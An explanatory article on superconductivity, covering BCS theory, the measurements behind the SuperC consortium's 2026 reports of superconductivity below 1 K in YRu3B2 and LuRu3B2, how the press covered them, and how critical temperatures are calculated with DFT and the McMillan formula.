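# Machine learning in the search for new superconductors: the SuperC discovery of YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2

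## What is a superconductor, and why are new ones hard to find?

A superconductor is a material that, below a certain temperature, carries electric current without resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 in mercury cooled with liquid helium. Today superconducting coils produce the strong magnetic fields in hospital MRI scanners and particle accelerators. They all need cooling, which is usually expensive, and for more than a century researchers have looked for materials that need less of it. In 2026 SuperC, a consortium of physicists coordinated by Aalto University in Finland, reported two new superconductors, YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2, after using machine learning to help choose which materials to make.

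### Zero resistance and the critical temperature

In a copper wire, electrons collide with vibrating atoms and flaws in the crystal, and the collisions turn electrical energy into heat. Cooling the copper gradually lowers its resistance, but never to zero. In a superconductor, the resistance drops abruptly to zero at a temperature called the critical temperature, or Tc. Below Tc, a current in a closed loop of the material can circulate indefinitely with no power source.

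In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld cooled tin and lead in a magnetic field and found that the metals expelled the field as they passed below Tc. A metal that only had zero resistance would instead trap whatever field was already inside it. This expulsion, called the Meissner effect, is also a useful check on a new material. Resistance can vanish even if only one thin superconducting path runs through an otherwise ordinary sample, but the strength of the expulsion shows how much of the sample superconducts. A strong enough magnetic field destroys superconductivity even below Tc.

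Physicists give these temperatures in kelvin (K). One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, −273.15 °C. In practice, these temperatures matter mainly because they determine which liquid can do the cooling. The older examples in the table come from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026), and the two SuperC values come from the discovery paper, *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2026).

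| Temperature | What it marks | Superconductors with a Tc in this region |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 K | Special laboratory refrigerators | YRu3B2 (0.81 K), LuRu3B2 (0.95 K) |
| 4.2 K | Helium boils | Mercury (4.2 K) |
| About 20 K | Hydrogen boils | Nb3Ge (23.2 K) |
| 77 K | Nitrogen boils | YBa2Cu3O7 (93 K) |
| About 300 K | Room temperature | None at ordinary pressure |

Each step down the table, towards higher temperatures, makes cooling easier. Liquid helium keeps MRI magnets at about 4 K, and liquid hydrogen would be significantly cheaper, according to *Using computations to accelerate the search for new superconductors*, an article from NCCR MARVEL, a Swiss centre for computational materials research. Liquid nitrogen is cheaper still.

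### How vibrations pair electrons

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained in 1957 how superconductivity arises from the behaviour of electrons and atoms. The central claim of their explanation, called BCS theory, is that certain electrons inside a crystal attract each other enough to form pairs, even though electrons repel each other.

The attraction comes from the metal's crystal, a regular array of positively charged ions with electrons moving among them. An electron that passes between ions pulls them slightly towards its path. The ions are thousands of times heavier than the electron, so they respond slowly and are still bunched together after it has gone. Their concentrated positive charge attracts a second electron. Because of the delay, the two electrons don't have to be close together, which keeps their repulsion weak. In quantum terms, they have exchanged a phonon,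 the smallest unit of vibration of the atoms in a crystal.

Experiments in 1950 had already given evidence for the role of vibrations by showing that Tc depends on which isotope of an element a sample contains. Isotopes of an element have almost identical chemistry but different masses, so the change in Tc suggested that the motion of the atoms affects superconductivity.

Pairing also explains the missing resistance. The pairs, called Cooper pairs, overlap heavily and form one shared quantum state that flows together. A lone electron can lose energy in any small collision, but a collision can take energy from the shared state only by breaking a pair, which requires a minimum energy called the superconducting gap. At low temperatures, collisions have too little energy to do this. As the material warms, heat breaks more pairs, until the shared state disappears at Tc. A material whose electrons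 pair through phonons is called a conventional superconductor.

### Bands, the Fermi level and the density of states

Only some of a metal's electrons can take part in this. In a single atom, an electron can have only certain energies. When atoms join in a crystal, these levels spread into ranges called energy bands, and within a band an electron's energy depends on its momentum. Electrons fill the states from the lowest energy up, since no two can occupy the same state, and the energy where the filled states end is the Fermi level. In a metal, this level lies inside a band. Only electrons near it have empty states close enough in energy to move into, so only they can respond to a voltage or to each other.

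The density of states is the number of electron states per unit of energy. Where it is high at the Fermi level, many electrons are available to form pairs. A flat band, whose energy hardly changes with momentum, packs its states into a narrow range of energy and can raise the density of states sharply. Flat bands are one reason the SuperC team looked at the family of crystals it did.

Pickett (2022), in *Room Temperature Superconductivity*, a review of how theory came to predict superconductors, gives the main result of BCS theory in one line:

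Tc = 1.14 × Ω × exp(−1 / (N(0) × V))

Here Ω is the typical frequency of the phonons, expressed as a temperature, N(0) is the density of states at the Fermi level, and V is the net attraction between electrons, which is the attraction caused by phonons minus the electrical repulsion. In a crystal where Ω corresponds to 300 K, Tc is 2.3 K if N(0) × V is 0.2 and about 12 K if it is 0.3, so a 50% increase in the product raises Tc about fivefold. The formula holds only for weak attraction, and physicists now use more elaborate versions, but Tc remains very sensitive to the strength of the coupling. A modest error in the coupling strength therefore produces a large error in Tc, which makes Tc hard to predict even when the mechanism is not in doubt.

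### Superconductors that BCS theory does not cover

Phonon pairing applies to only about a third of known superconductors, Tran, Dam and colleagues estimate in *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025). The rest are unconventional. The best known are the cuprates, ceramics with layers of copper and oxygen atoms. Their parent compounds are insulators because the electrons repel one another so strongly that they stay in place. Superconductivity appears only when chemists alter the composition to add or remove electrons. Magnetic interactions seem to be involved, but how the electrons pair is an open question. Theorists have proposed dozens of mechanisms for the unconventional classes.

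Even the basic behaviour of the cuprates is still in dispute. Above Tc, many of them show a pseudogap, a partial loss of electron states near the Fermi level. Physicists have long argued over whether it is a first step towards superconductivity or competes with it. *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) described new evidence in October for competition between two quantum states, which suggests that the pseudogap may not help superconductivity.

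This gap in understanding is a problem because unconventional materials hold the records at ordinary pressure. The best conventional superconductor at that pressure, magnesium diboride (MgB2), has a Tc of 39 K. The cuprate HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ reached 133 K in 1993, and that record stood for over three decades until Deng and colleagues reached up to 151 K with the same compound. They squeezed small crystals to between 10 and 30 gigapascals (roughly 100,000 to 300,000 atmospheres), cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, which trapped some of the high-pressure state. The trapped state is fragile. Tc fell from 147 K to 143 K in one sample after the team warmed it to room temperature.

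### Why industry still uses niobium

Superconductors that work in liquid nitrogen have mostly not replaced the ones that need liquid helium. Cerqueira, Sanna and Marques (2023), in *Sampling the Whole Materials Space for Conventional Superconducting Materials*, point out that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and the international fusion reactor ITER both rely on niobium–titanium alloys and the compound Nb3Sn, which engineers were already using in the 1970s.

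A magnet needs many kilometres of wire, so a superconductor's mechanical properties matter as much as its electrical ones. Niobium–titanium has a Tc of only about 10 K, but it is ductile, and a factory can draw it into fine filaments inside a copper wire. Nb3Sn has a higher Tc, about 18 K, but it is brittle, which helps explain why niobium–titanium became the more common of the two. Cuprates are also brittle, and a long piece consists of many small crystal grains that pass current well from one to the next only if they line up. Hosono, Tanabe and colleagues (2015) explain in *Exploration of new superconductors and functional materials* that the tolerance in the YBa2Cu3O7 family is about 3 to 5 degrees, beyond which the current falls almost exponentially with the angle. Manufacturers can get round this by growing the cuprate as a film on a carefully textured metal tape, but long cables of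 this tape are complicated and expensive to make.

Niobium is costly and in limited supply, so new conventional superconductors would be useful even if their Tc fell far short of room temperature. Examples include a ductile one made from common elements, or one with a Tc comfortably above 20 K that hydrogen could cool.

### A century of mostly accidental discovery

Between 1911 and the early 1970s, the record Tc rose from 4 K to 23 K, about 3 K a decade. Much of the later progress in that period came from chemists who made one compound after another, following rules of thumb. The most famous rules were those of Bernd Matthias, whose group led the field in the 1950s and early 1960s. According to Pickett, Matthias looked for cubic crystals, metals with d electrons (a type of outer electron) at the Fermi level, and certain ratios of electrons to atoms, which turned out to indicate a high density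 of states. The unwritten rules were to avoid oxygen, magnetism and theorists.

The cuprates, discovered in 1986, are oxides in which magnetism is important. The next large family contains iron, the best-known magnetic element. Hideo Hosono's group in Tokyo found it in 2006 while searching for magnetic semiconductors. The first compound had a Tc of about 5 K. A related compound reached 26 K in 2008, and groups in China soon reached 55 K. Rules drawn from the known superconductors had pointed away from both families, and a machine-learning model trained on known materials can miss new families for the same reason.

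BCS theory did not make discoveries much less accidental. Albu Mustaf and colleagues count even MgB2 among the accidents, although the theory covers it. Physicists knew that vibrations pair electrons, but to find which compounds have the right vibrations they had to calculate the coupling between electrons and phonons in each specific crystal. According to Pickett, they could do this only from about 2000, and by then theory could supply the Tc of a known compound. Yet in 2015 Hosono and his co-workers still wrote that no theory could predict Tc quantitatively, and they compared the search to "a voyage in a big ocean without a precise compass". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Pickett's concerns conventional superconductors whose crystal structure is already known, while Hosono's group was looking for high Tc in families where no such theory exists.

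That group's own project shows how slow the search is with little to guide it. From March 2010 to March 2014, with funding from the Japanese government, more than 40 researchers in four teams examined over 1,000 materials picked by experienced solid-state chemists. Cerqueira and colleagues report that this yielded 100 new superconductors, mostly iron-based or similar. The project's own review is inconsistent, giving "several tens", a success rate of about 3%, and over 100 in different places. Perhaps the largest number counts chemical variants separately. By any of these counts, around 90% or more of the materials failed. The project first aimed to find a new superconductor that worked above 77 K, but its best result was 56 to 58 K. It also produced a highly efficient catalyst for making ammonia, and the teams published a list of some 700 failures, which researchers in this field seldom do.

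Päivi Törmä, the Aalto physicist who leads SuperC, says in the university's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* that researchers have recognised over 7,000 superconductors, mostly by serendipity, and that theory has predicted the viability of only about 20. Both figures depend on what one counts. The 20 presumably includes only predictions that experiments later confirmed, since theorists have published thousands in all. Tran and colleagues similarly write of "dozens" that laboratories have made and tested. The 7,000 must include a great many unconventional materials and variants. Bercx, Poncé and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the landscape of Bardeen–Cooper–Schrieffer superconductors in experimentally known compounds*, count only conventional superconductors with a fixed chemical formula that work at ordinary pressure, and arrive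 at around one hundred by the end of the twentieth century, or roughly one a year.

Most of the successful predictions are hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen, at very high pressure. In 2004 the physicist Neil Ashcroft proposed looking for high Tc in them. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate fast, which raises Tc. Theorists then calculated which hydrides should form under pressure and what their Tc would be, and experimenters made them. One of them, LaH10, superconducts at up to 260 K under 190 gigapascals, nearly two million atmospheres. "We built this material on a computer first," Russell Hemley, who led the team behind it, said in Scientific American's *New Clues in the Hunt for a Room-Temperature Superconductor*.

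Theorists looking for superconducting hydrides knew to start from hydrogen. Researchers looking for superconductors that work at ordinary pressure have no equally good clue, and about a hundred elements can combine in billions of ways, according to Aalto University's *How to search for a material that does not yet exist*. Nobody can run the full calculation on every combination, let alone make them all, so SuperC first used machine learning to shorten the list.

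## What did the SuperC team announce, and what did it measure?

SuperC aims to find a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure by 2033. The two compounds it announced in June 2026 superconduct only below 1 K, but they matter as a test of the search method. How much they matter depends on whether they really superconduct and how accurately the team measured them.

### A consortium with a deadline

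Päivi Törmä started SuperC because she wanted to use her knowledge of superconductivity against climate change. According to Aalto University's *Researchers aim to realize room-temperature superconductors starting with €2.7M in new funding*, computing and communications cause an estimated 2 to 4% of the world's carbon emissions. Ordinary electronics lose part of their energy as heat.

In its press release on the discovery, Aalto University says the consortium began in 2023, but its article *Professor Päivi Törmä and the SuperC consortium pursue room-temperature superconductivity* gives 2022. The idea may date from 2022 and the working group from 2023. The members first met in southern Finland in September 2023, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *The SuperC consortium tries to find a material that is superconducting* (2025).

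Törmä started SuperC with ten other research leaders. It now has 14 group leaders and more than 50 researchers in Europe and the United States. Aalto calls it the first coordinated global collaboration to find new superconductors. Hosono's earlier project was also a coordinated search, but it was based in Japan.

Most of the money is private, because Törmä found no suitable public funding. The first large grants came from two Finnish foundations, with €2 million from the Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation and €695,000 from the Keele Foundation. The Kavli Foundation, the Klaus Tschira Stiftung and the philanthropist Kevin Wells later added a multimillion-dollar grant for eight researchers to design, make and test new materials. One of the eight is Emilia Morosan, whose laboratory at Rice University in Houston makes and measures materials for the consortium (Rice University, *Emilia Morosan on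 team awarded Kavli Foundation grant for quantum geometry-enabled superconductivity*).

### Three preprints in one month

Two other groups reported superconductivity in YRu3B2 before SuperC did. In December 2025, Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues in Gdańsk posted *YRu3B2* (2025), which reported a Tc of 0.63 K. Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues in Tokyo followed with *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (2025), dated 11 December, which reported a Tc of 0.7 K. SuperC dated its preprint, *Superconductivity in YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025), 22 December and noted that the other two papers had appeared while the team was writing.

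This weakens SuperC's claim to have discovered YRu3B2, although the consortium had published its prediction for the compound earlier that year. The result itself is more convincing because three laboratories made their own samples and all found superconductivity. LuRu3B2 has less support because SuperC was the only one of the three teams to measure it.

YRu3B2 was also already known. Gaggl and colleagues point out that H. C. Ku and three co-workers made it in 1980 and found no superconductivity down to 1.2 K. That is about 0.4 K above its transition temperature, and close to the lowest temperature that a laboratory can easily reach by pumping on ordinary liquid helium. Ku's group did find superconductivity in the related compound ThRu3B2, at 1.6 to 1.8 K.

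SuperC's paper later appeared in *Physical Review Research*, apparently before 29 June 2026, since Aalto's press release of that date described it as recently published. Zhang (2026), in *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料* ("Machine learning picks out two new superconducting materials"), an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, gave 29 June as the publication date. Zhang probably mistook the date of the press release for that of the paper.

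### How the team made the compounds

Rose Albu Mustaf, a graduate student, and Sajilesh Kunhiparambath, a postdoctoral researcher, both worked in Morosan's laboratory and contributed equally to the paper. The group started by weighing out ruthenium, boron and either yttrium or lutetium, each 99.99% pure, with three ruthenium atoms and two boron atoms for every atom of yttrium or lutetium.

They then melted the mixture with an electric arc. Ruthenium and boron both melt above 2,000 °C, which is too hot for most furnaces and crucibles. In arc melting, the metal sits on a copper hearth that is cooled with water so that it doesn't melt. Argon gas around the sample keeps oxygen away. The group melted each sample several times to mix the elements evenly.

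Weighing the sample before and after melting shows whether any of it has escaped. Winiarski and colleagues found that boron tends to scatter when the arc first touches it, and losing boron would change the sample's intended composition. Morosan's group found a negligible loss of mass.

The team then checked that the elements had formed the right crystal by grinding up some of the material and directing X-rays at the powder. The regularly spaced atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. The team compared the measured pattern with one calculated for the expected structure, and adjusted the size of the repeating unit in the calculation until the two patterns agreed.

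They agreed, apart from one tiny peak from leftover ruthenium in the lutetium sample. Ruthenium is a superconductor, but only below about 0.5 K, so it can't explain a transition at 0.95 K. In both compounds, the ruthenium atoms lie in flat layers and form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, named after a Japanese basket weave.

The samples were polycrystalline, made up of many small crystals pointing in different directions. Such samples are enough to establish superconductivity, but measurements on them average out any differences between directions in the crystal. The usual measurement of how many mobile electrons the material contains was also not possible on these samples. When Albu Mustaf and colleagues estimated how far a magnetic field penetrates the superconductors, they therefore had to assume three mobile electrons for each yttrium or lutetium atom.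 This makes their result, about 32 nanometres for both compounds, a rough estimate.

### Why one test is not enough

Bulk superconductivity means that the whole sample superconducts, not just an impurity or a thin layer. Physicists usually establish it by combining measurements of resistivity, magnetization and specific heat, because each can be misleading on its own.

Resistivity, the obvious test, can't rule out that only a single thin path through the sample is superconducting. SuperC relied on the other two measurements in its December preprint and added resistivity in a revised version. In the Tokyo experiment on YRu3B2, Gaggl and colleagues passed a small current through a bar of the material and measured the voltage with a separate pair of contacts, so that contact resistance did not affect the result. As the bar cooled, its resistivity fell to half the normal value at 0.78 K and to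 5% at 0.75 K.

Morosan's group measured the samples' magnetization, which reveals the Meissner effect, in a field of 0.5 millitesla (mT), about ten times as strong as the Earth's. The samples began to expel the field at 0.70 K for YRu3B2 and 0.93 K for LuRu3B2. From the strength of the expulsion, the team calculated that close to 100% of the yttrium sample and 90% of the lutetium sample was superconducting. The calculation depends on the sample's shape, because a superconducting sphere distorts the field around it and gives a signal 1.5 times as strong as a needle pointing along the field. The team treated its samples as nearly spherical, so the difference between 100% and 90% may not be meaningful.

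Even a fraction of 100% does not prove that the interior superconducts. If a sample is cooled without a magnetic field and one is then applied, currents in a superconducting outer layer can keep the field out of the interior. Gaggl and colleagues therefore argue that the final confirmation must come from measuring a thermal property without a magnetic field.

### What the specific heat shows

Specific heat is the amount of heat it takes to warm a material by one degree. Every part of the sample contributes to it, so a thin superconducting layer would barely change the total.

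In an ordinary metal close to absolute zero, the electrons' share of the specific heat is proportional to temperature. In a superconductor just below Tc, warming it also breaks Cooper pairs, which takes extra heat. The specific heat therefore jumps as the material cools through Tc. For weak coupling, BCS theory predicts a jump equal to 1.43 times the electrons' specific heat just above Tc.

Morosan's group measured specific heat down to 0.06 K in a dilution refrigerator. They found sharp jumps at 0.81 K in YRu3B2 and 0.95 K in LuRu3B2, which the team reports as the Tc values. The jumps were 1.1 and 1.26 times the normal-state electronic specific heat, or 77% and 88% of what BCS theory predicts.

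A small jump can mean that part of the sample is not superconducting, but that is unlikely to be the main reason here. At 0.06 K the electrons' contribution had almost disappeared, so nearly all of the electrons that could pair had done so. Albu Mustaf and colleagues suggest that the boundaries between the small crystals might be responsible, or that the superconducting gap might differ between groups of electrons. Sample quality probably plays some part in YRu3B2, since the Tokyo team measured a jump of 1.30 in the same compound.

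A jump in specific heat isn't conclusive by itself either, because other changes in a material, such as the onset of magnetic order, can also cause one. But stronger magnetic fields moved the jumps in these samples to lower temperatures, as they should in a superconductor, and the samples began to expel a field at about the same temperatures as the jumps. It is hard to explain all of this without bulk superconductivity.

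| Measurement at Rice University | YRu3B2 | LuRu3B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tc from specific heat, no field | 0.81 K | 0.95 K |
| Tc from magnetization, 0.5 mT field | 0.70 K | 0.93 K |
| Superconducting fraction | about 100% | about 90% |
| Specific-heat jump (BCS theory: 1.43) | 1.1 | 1.26 |
| Lower critical field, at 0.4 K | 3.5 mT | 4.8 mT |
| Upper critical field, extrapolated to 0 K | 73 mT | 97 mT |

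### Some loose ends in the data

For YRu3B2, the two values of Tc differ by 0.11 K. Albu Mustaf and colleagues attribute this to the 0.5 mT field in the magnetization test, since a magnetic field lowers Tc. But their critical-field results imply that a field this weak should lower it by less than 0.01 K. Perhaps the thermometers in the two instruments gave slightly different readings, or the team used different pieces of the material. Specific heat measurements in the three laboratories gave values from 0.63 K to 0.81 K, so it is safer to say that YRu3B2 superconducts below 0.6 to 0.8 K.

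The team also used its data to estimate the electron-phonon coupling constant, λ, which measures how strongly electrons interact with the crystal's vibrations. It obtained 0.44 for YRu3B2 and 0.41 for LuRu3B2, both typical of weak coupling. The estimate uses the Debye temperature, which is higher in crystals whose atoms vibrate faster. The preprint reports 284 K for YRu3B2 and 453 K for LuRu3B2. The higher value for LuRu3B2 is surprising because lutetium atoms are about twice as heavy as yttrium atoms and should vibrate more slowly.

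The preprint's two Debye temperatures are probably swapped. Its own specific-heat data and formula give about 418 K for YRu3B2 and 290 K for LuRu3B2, and the Gdańsk team found 420 K for YRu3B2. With the corrected temperatures, the coupling constant λ is about 0.41 for YRu3B2 and 0.45 for LuRu3B2. The coupling is still weak, but it is now stronger in LuRu3B2, which has the higher Tc.

The critical fields are less certain than Tc. Both compounds keep a weak magnetic field out completely. Above the lower critical field, thin threads of the field enter the material while the rest of it goes on superconducting. Above the upper critical field, Hc2, superconductivity disappears. To find Hc2, the team measured how different fields shifted the specific-heat jump, and fitted the results to a standard curve:

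Hc2(T) = Hc2(0) × (1 − (T/Tc)²) / (1 + (T/Tc)²)

Here Hc2(0) is the upper critical field at absolute zero. For LuRu3B2, the curve agrees with the magnetization data, which put Hc2 at about 70 mT at 0.4 K. For YRu3B2, a separate magnetic signal from the sample hid the point where superconductivity ended, so magnetization showed only that Hc2 was probably below 300 mT. The curve for YRu3B2 gives about 44 mT at 0.4 K, while the Tokyo team measured 30 mT. SuperC has not explained why the upper critical field behaves unexpectedly at the lowest temperatures. This leaves questions about the details of the superconducting state, but it doesn't cast doubt on the superconductivity itself.

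### How the news reported it

The headline of Aalto's press release is about thousands more superconductors to come. The release does not include either new compound's Tc. It describes the extreme cooling that known superconductors need and SuperC's hope of finding one that does not need it, but a reader could easily miss that the two new ones need more cooling than most. The release also leaves out the teams in Tokyo and Gdańsk.

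Several news reports also gave no critical temperatures. One of these, Zhu and Xu's (2026) *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体* ("Researchers use AI to discover two new superconductors"), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, followed the release closely.

The Taiwanese site TechNews went further and called the compounds room-temperature superconductors in its headline, *人工幾十年只找到 20 種，AI 一出手就發現兩種室溫超導體新材料* (2026; roughly, "Humans found only 20 in decades, AI finds two new room-temperature superconductors at its first attempt"). Both claims are wrong, because the compounds superconduct almost 300 degrees below room temperature, and 20 is Törmä's figure for superconductors that theory had predicted, not all those people have found. The article's summary more accurately described room-temperature superconductivity as something the method might lead to.

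The editors of Science and Technology Daily were more careful, warning in a comment printed with Zhang's article that getting from these materials to a room-temperature superconductor would require solving problems of stability and manufacturing and reaching a much higher Tc. But they did not give the critical temperatures either. Aalto's own later article, *What's it like to try to create a material that doesn't exist?*, gave them as about one kelvin, far below room temperature.

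### What a Tc below 1 K means for use

Most superconducting devices run at 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, according to Aalto. At that temperature, YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2 are ordinary metals with electrical resistance. A device made from either would need a more complicated refrigerator and would have to run well below Tc, because the current and magnetic field that a superconductor can withstand fall to zero as it approaches Tc.

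The low critical fields also rule out using the compounds in strong magnets. An MRI scanner typically needs a field of 1.5 or 3 tesla, at least 15 times the field that would destroy superconductivity in LuRu3B2 even at absolute zero.

A superconductor with a Tc of about 1 K can still be useful. Many quantum computers use circuits made of aluminium, which has a Tc of about 1.2 K, and run in dilution refrigerators at a few hundredths of a kelvin. But there is no obvious reason to replace aluminium with YRu3B2 or LuRu3B2, because aluminium is cheap and easy to turn into thin films, while ruthenium is rare and expensive.

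## How can a critical temperature be calculated before a material is made?

Physicists can estimate the Tc of a conventional superconductor from the elements it contains and how their atoms are arranged. They can calculate almost everything else they need from quantum mechanics. The main exception is the strength of the repulsion between electrons, for which they usually assume a value. In a large search, they run the faster parts of the calculation first and rule out most compounds before starting the slower parts.

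### Could the crystal exist?

The calculation needs a crystal structure, which consists of the shape of the unit cell (the block that repeats throughout the crystal) and the position of every atom inside it. A chemical formula alone is not enough, because the same atoms can often pack together in several ways, each with its own Tc. For known compounds, X-ray measurements supply the structure. For unknown ones, researchers often take a known structure and swap some of the elements. For example, Gibson, Hire and colleagues replaced some of the niobium in Be2Nb3 with hafnium (*Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery*, 2025).

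The new compound may not be stable. Its elements might release energy when they combine, but release even more by forming other compounds. Researchers therefore compare its energy with those of all the known compounds of the same elements. The most stable of these, and mixtures of them, make up the convex hull. A compound on the hull is stable. A compound above it would release energy by decomposing into its most stable competitors, and its distance from the hull is the amount released per atom. Cerqueira and colleagues calculated that ZrH3 is 94 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above the hull, so it would tend to break up into ZrH2 and hydrogen gas. For comparison, the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature is about 26 meV.

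Researchers also accept compounds slightly above the hull. Diamond is one example, because graphite is more stable at ordinary pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly to notice. Cerqueira and colleagues set a limit of 50 meV per atom for most of their search, and Gibson and colleagues allowed 100 or 200 meV per atom. A higher limit includes more compounds that chemists could make, but also more that they couldn't. The check takes little computation because databases already contain the energies of most competing materials, but it doesn't show how to make the compound.

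### The electrons

The energies in this comparison come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. Electrons repel one another, so the motion of each depends on all the others, and the exact equations cannot be solved for a real crystal. In the 1960s, Walter Kohn and his co-workers showed that the lowest energy of such a system depends only on the density of electrons at each point in space. Physicists can therefore solve a much easier problem, replacing the real electrons with imaginary independent ones that have the same density.

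The replacement would be exact if physicists knew the contribution to the energy that comes from the way electrons avoid each other. They have only approximations for it, and the choice can matter. For the layered compound LiMoN2, Cerqueira and colleagues found that switching from one common approximation to another raised the calculated Tc by almost 50%.

A DFT program first shifts the atoms until the forces on them vanish. It then calculates the energy bands, the Fermi level and the density of states. Researchers can then discard insulators, which have no electrons free to pair, and materials the calculation shows to be magnetic. Bozier, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *High-throughput superconducting Tc predictions through density of states rescaling* that even an accurate density of states usually takes very little computation compared with the next step.

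### Why the phonons and the coupling cost so much

Physicists find the phonons by treating the atoms as masses joined by springs. They use quantum mechanics to calculate the stiffness of the springs, which is how much the forces on the other atoms change when one atom moves slightly. One way is to displace atoms in a large simulated block of crystal and repeat the DFT calculation for each displacement. Density-functional perturbation theory (DFPT) instead calculates the electrons' response to a tiny displacement directly. Searches for superconductors mostly use DFPT, because the coupling between electrons and phonons depends on the same response.

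Each phonon is a wave with its own wavelength and direction. For each wave, a crystal with n atoms in its unit cell can vibrate in 3n ways. YRu3B2 has six atoms in its cell, so each wave has 18 vibrations. Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated these for a 4 × 4 × 4 grid of waves, or 1,152 vibrations in all, although the crystal's symmetry makes many of them equivalent. Calculating the electrons' response to one vibration takes at least about as much computation as an ordinary DFT calculation. This is the main reason DFPT is the bottleneck.

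A second difficulty is calculating the coupling, which depends on how strongly phonons scatter electrons from one state into another, averaged over all pairs of states at the Fermi level. These pairs are a small fraction of the total, so a coarse grid can easily miss them. *Non-uniform grids to accelerate electron-phonon coupling calculations for superconductivity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the hydride LaH10, using a quantity that measures how many pairs are available. It was large on a grid of 15 × 15 × 15 points, zero at 16 × 16 × 16, large at 19 × 19 × 19 and zero at 21 × 21 × 21. None of these values is reliable, and getting a reliable one would require a much finer grid.

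Fine grids take a lot of computing time. Chen and Yildirim (2026), in *Periodic Trends and a Physics-Based Multistage Search for High-Tc Hydride Superconductors*, needed about 200 core-hours (one processor core running for 200 hours) to get a settled value of Tc for H3S. At that rate, 200,000 compounds would occupy a thousand cores for more than four years. H3S is also an easy case because it has only four atoms in its cell and a highly symmetric structure. Computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms.

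Physicists have found several ways to reduce the computation needed. Albu Mustaf and colleagues calculated the coupling on coarse grids and interpolated to 32 × 32 × 32 points. Wang and colleagues skip pairs of states that are not both close to the Fermi level. In aluminium, this cut the number of couplings from 204,680 to 2,538 and the time from 127 minutes to 3, while the calculated Tc stayed at 1.2 K. Bozier and colleagues keep the coarse grid but correct the result with an accurate density of states, since the coupling is proportional to it. This helps most when the Fermi level sits on a sharp peak in the density of states that a coarse grid would smooth away. Such materials are among the most promising, so without the correction a search could discard some of its best candidates.

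A search can also increase precision in stages. Bercx and colleagues started with 4,533 metals and a very coarse grid, kept those with a Tc above 1 K, recalculated them on a finer grid, and used interpolation for the best 949. The early estimates could be too high or too low. For MgB2, the direct calculation gave 25.6 K and interpolation gave 12.3 K, while for Nb3Sn the value rose from 11.8 K to 18.7 K. Of the 893 metals that remained after a further check for magnetism, 285 dropped out because the program ran out of memory or time or failed to reach a stable answer.

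### From the Eliashberg function to Tc

The result of all this work is the Eliashberg function, written α²F(ω). It shows, for each frequency ω, how many phonons the crystal has and how strongly they couple to electrons at the Fermi level. In symbols:

α²F(ω) = (1/N) × Σ |g|² × δ(ε₁) × δ(ε₂) × δ(ω − ω_ph)

The sum runs over every pair of electron states and every phonon that connects them. N is the density of states at the Fermi level, g is the scattering strength, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the energies of the two states measured from the Fermi level. Each δ is zero unless the quantity in its brackets is zero, so the sum includes only states at the Fermi level and phonons whose frequency ω_ph equals ω.

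Two numbers summarise the function. The first is the electron-phonon coupling constant λ:

λ = 2 × ∫ (α²F(ω) / ω) dω

The second is an average phonon frequency, ω_log. It is an average of the logarithm of the frequency, in which phonons count for more if they contribute more to λ:

ω_log = exp[(2/λ) × ∫ (α²F(ω) / ω) × ln ω dω]

William McMillan found a formula in 1968 that turns such numbers into a critical temperature. He solved the full equations of superconductivity numerically for many cases, using a phonon spectrum like that of niobium, and fitted a simple expression to the results. In its modern form it reads:

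Tc = (ω_log / 1.2) × exp[−1.04 × (1 + λ) / (λ − μ* × (1 + 0.62λ))]

The Coulomb parameter μ* represents the repulsion between electrons, weakened by the delay in the phonon attraction. Both λ and μ* are pure numbers, so Tc is in kelvin if ω_log is. As λ falls towards μ*, the denominator of the fraction in the exponent shrinks and Tc drops towards zero.

Philip Allen and Robert Dynes added two correction factors in 1975, one for strong coupling and one for the shape of the spectrum. For μ* = 0.10, the strong-coupling factor raises Tc by about 1% at λ = 0.37, 5% at λ = 1 and 13% at λ = 2, so it matters mainly for the best superconductors. Most searches now use this Allen-Dynes version, at least for their first estimate.

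### A worked example

In a set of nearly 7,000 calculated compounds, Cerqueira and colleagues found an average λ of 0.37 and an average ω_log of 229 K, which corresponds to about 4.8 trillion vibrations per second. They used μ* = 0.10. With these values, the top of the fraction in McMillan's formula is 1.04 × 1.37 = 1.425 and the bottom is 0.37 − 0.10 × 1.229 = 0.247, so the fraction equals 5.77. Multiplying exp(−5.77), or 0.0031, by 229/1.2, or 191 K, gives a Tc of about 0.6 K.

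With λ = 1.0 and everything else unchanged, the fraction is 2.08/0.838 = 2.48. The exponential is 0.084, which gives a Tc of about 16 K. Increasing the coupling by a factor of less than three therefore raises Tc by a factor of about 27.

| λ (with ω_log = 229 K) | Tc if μ* = 0.10 | Tc if μ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.6 K | 0.09 K |
| 0.50 | 2.8 K | 1.1 K |
| 0.75 | 9.4 K | 6.2 K |
| 1.00 | 16 K | 12 K |

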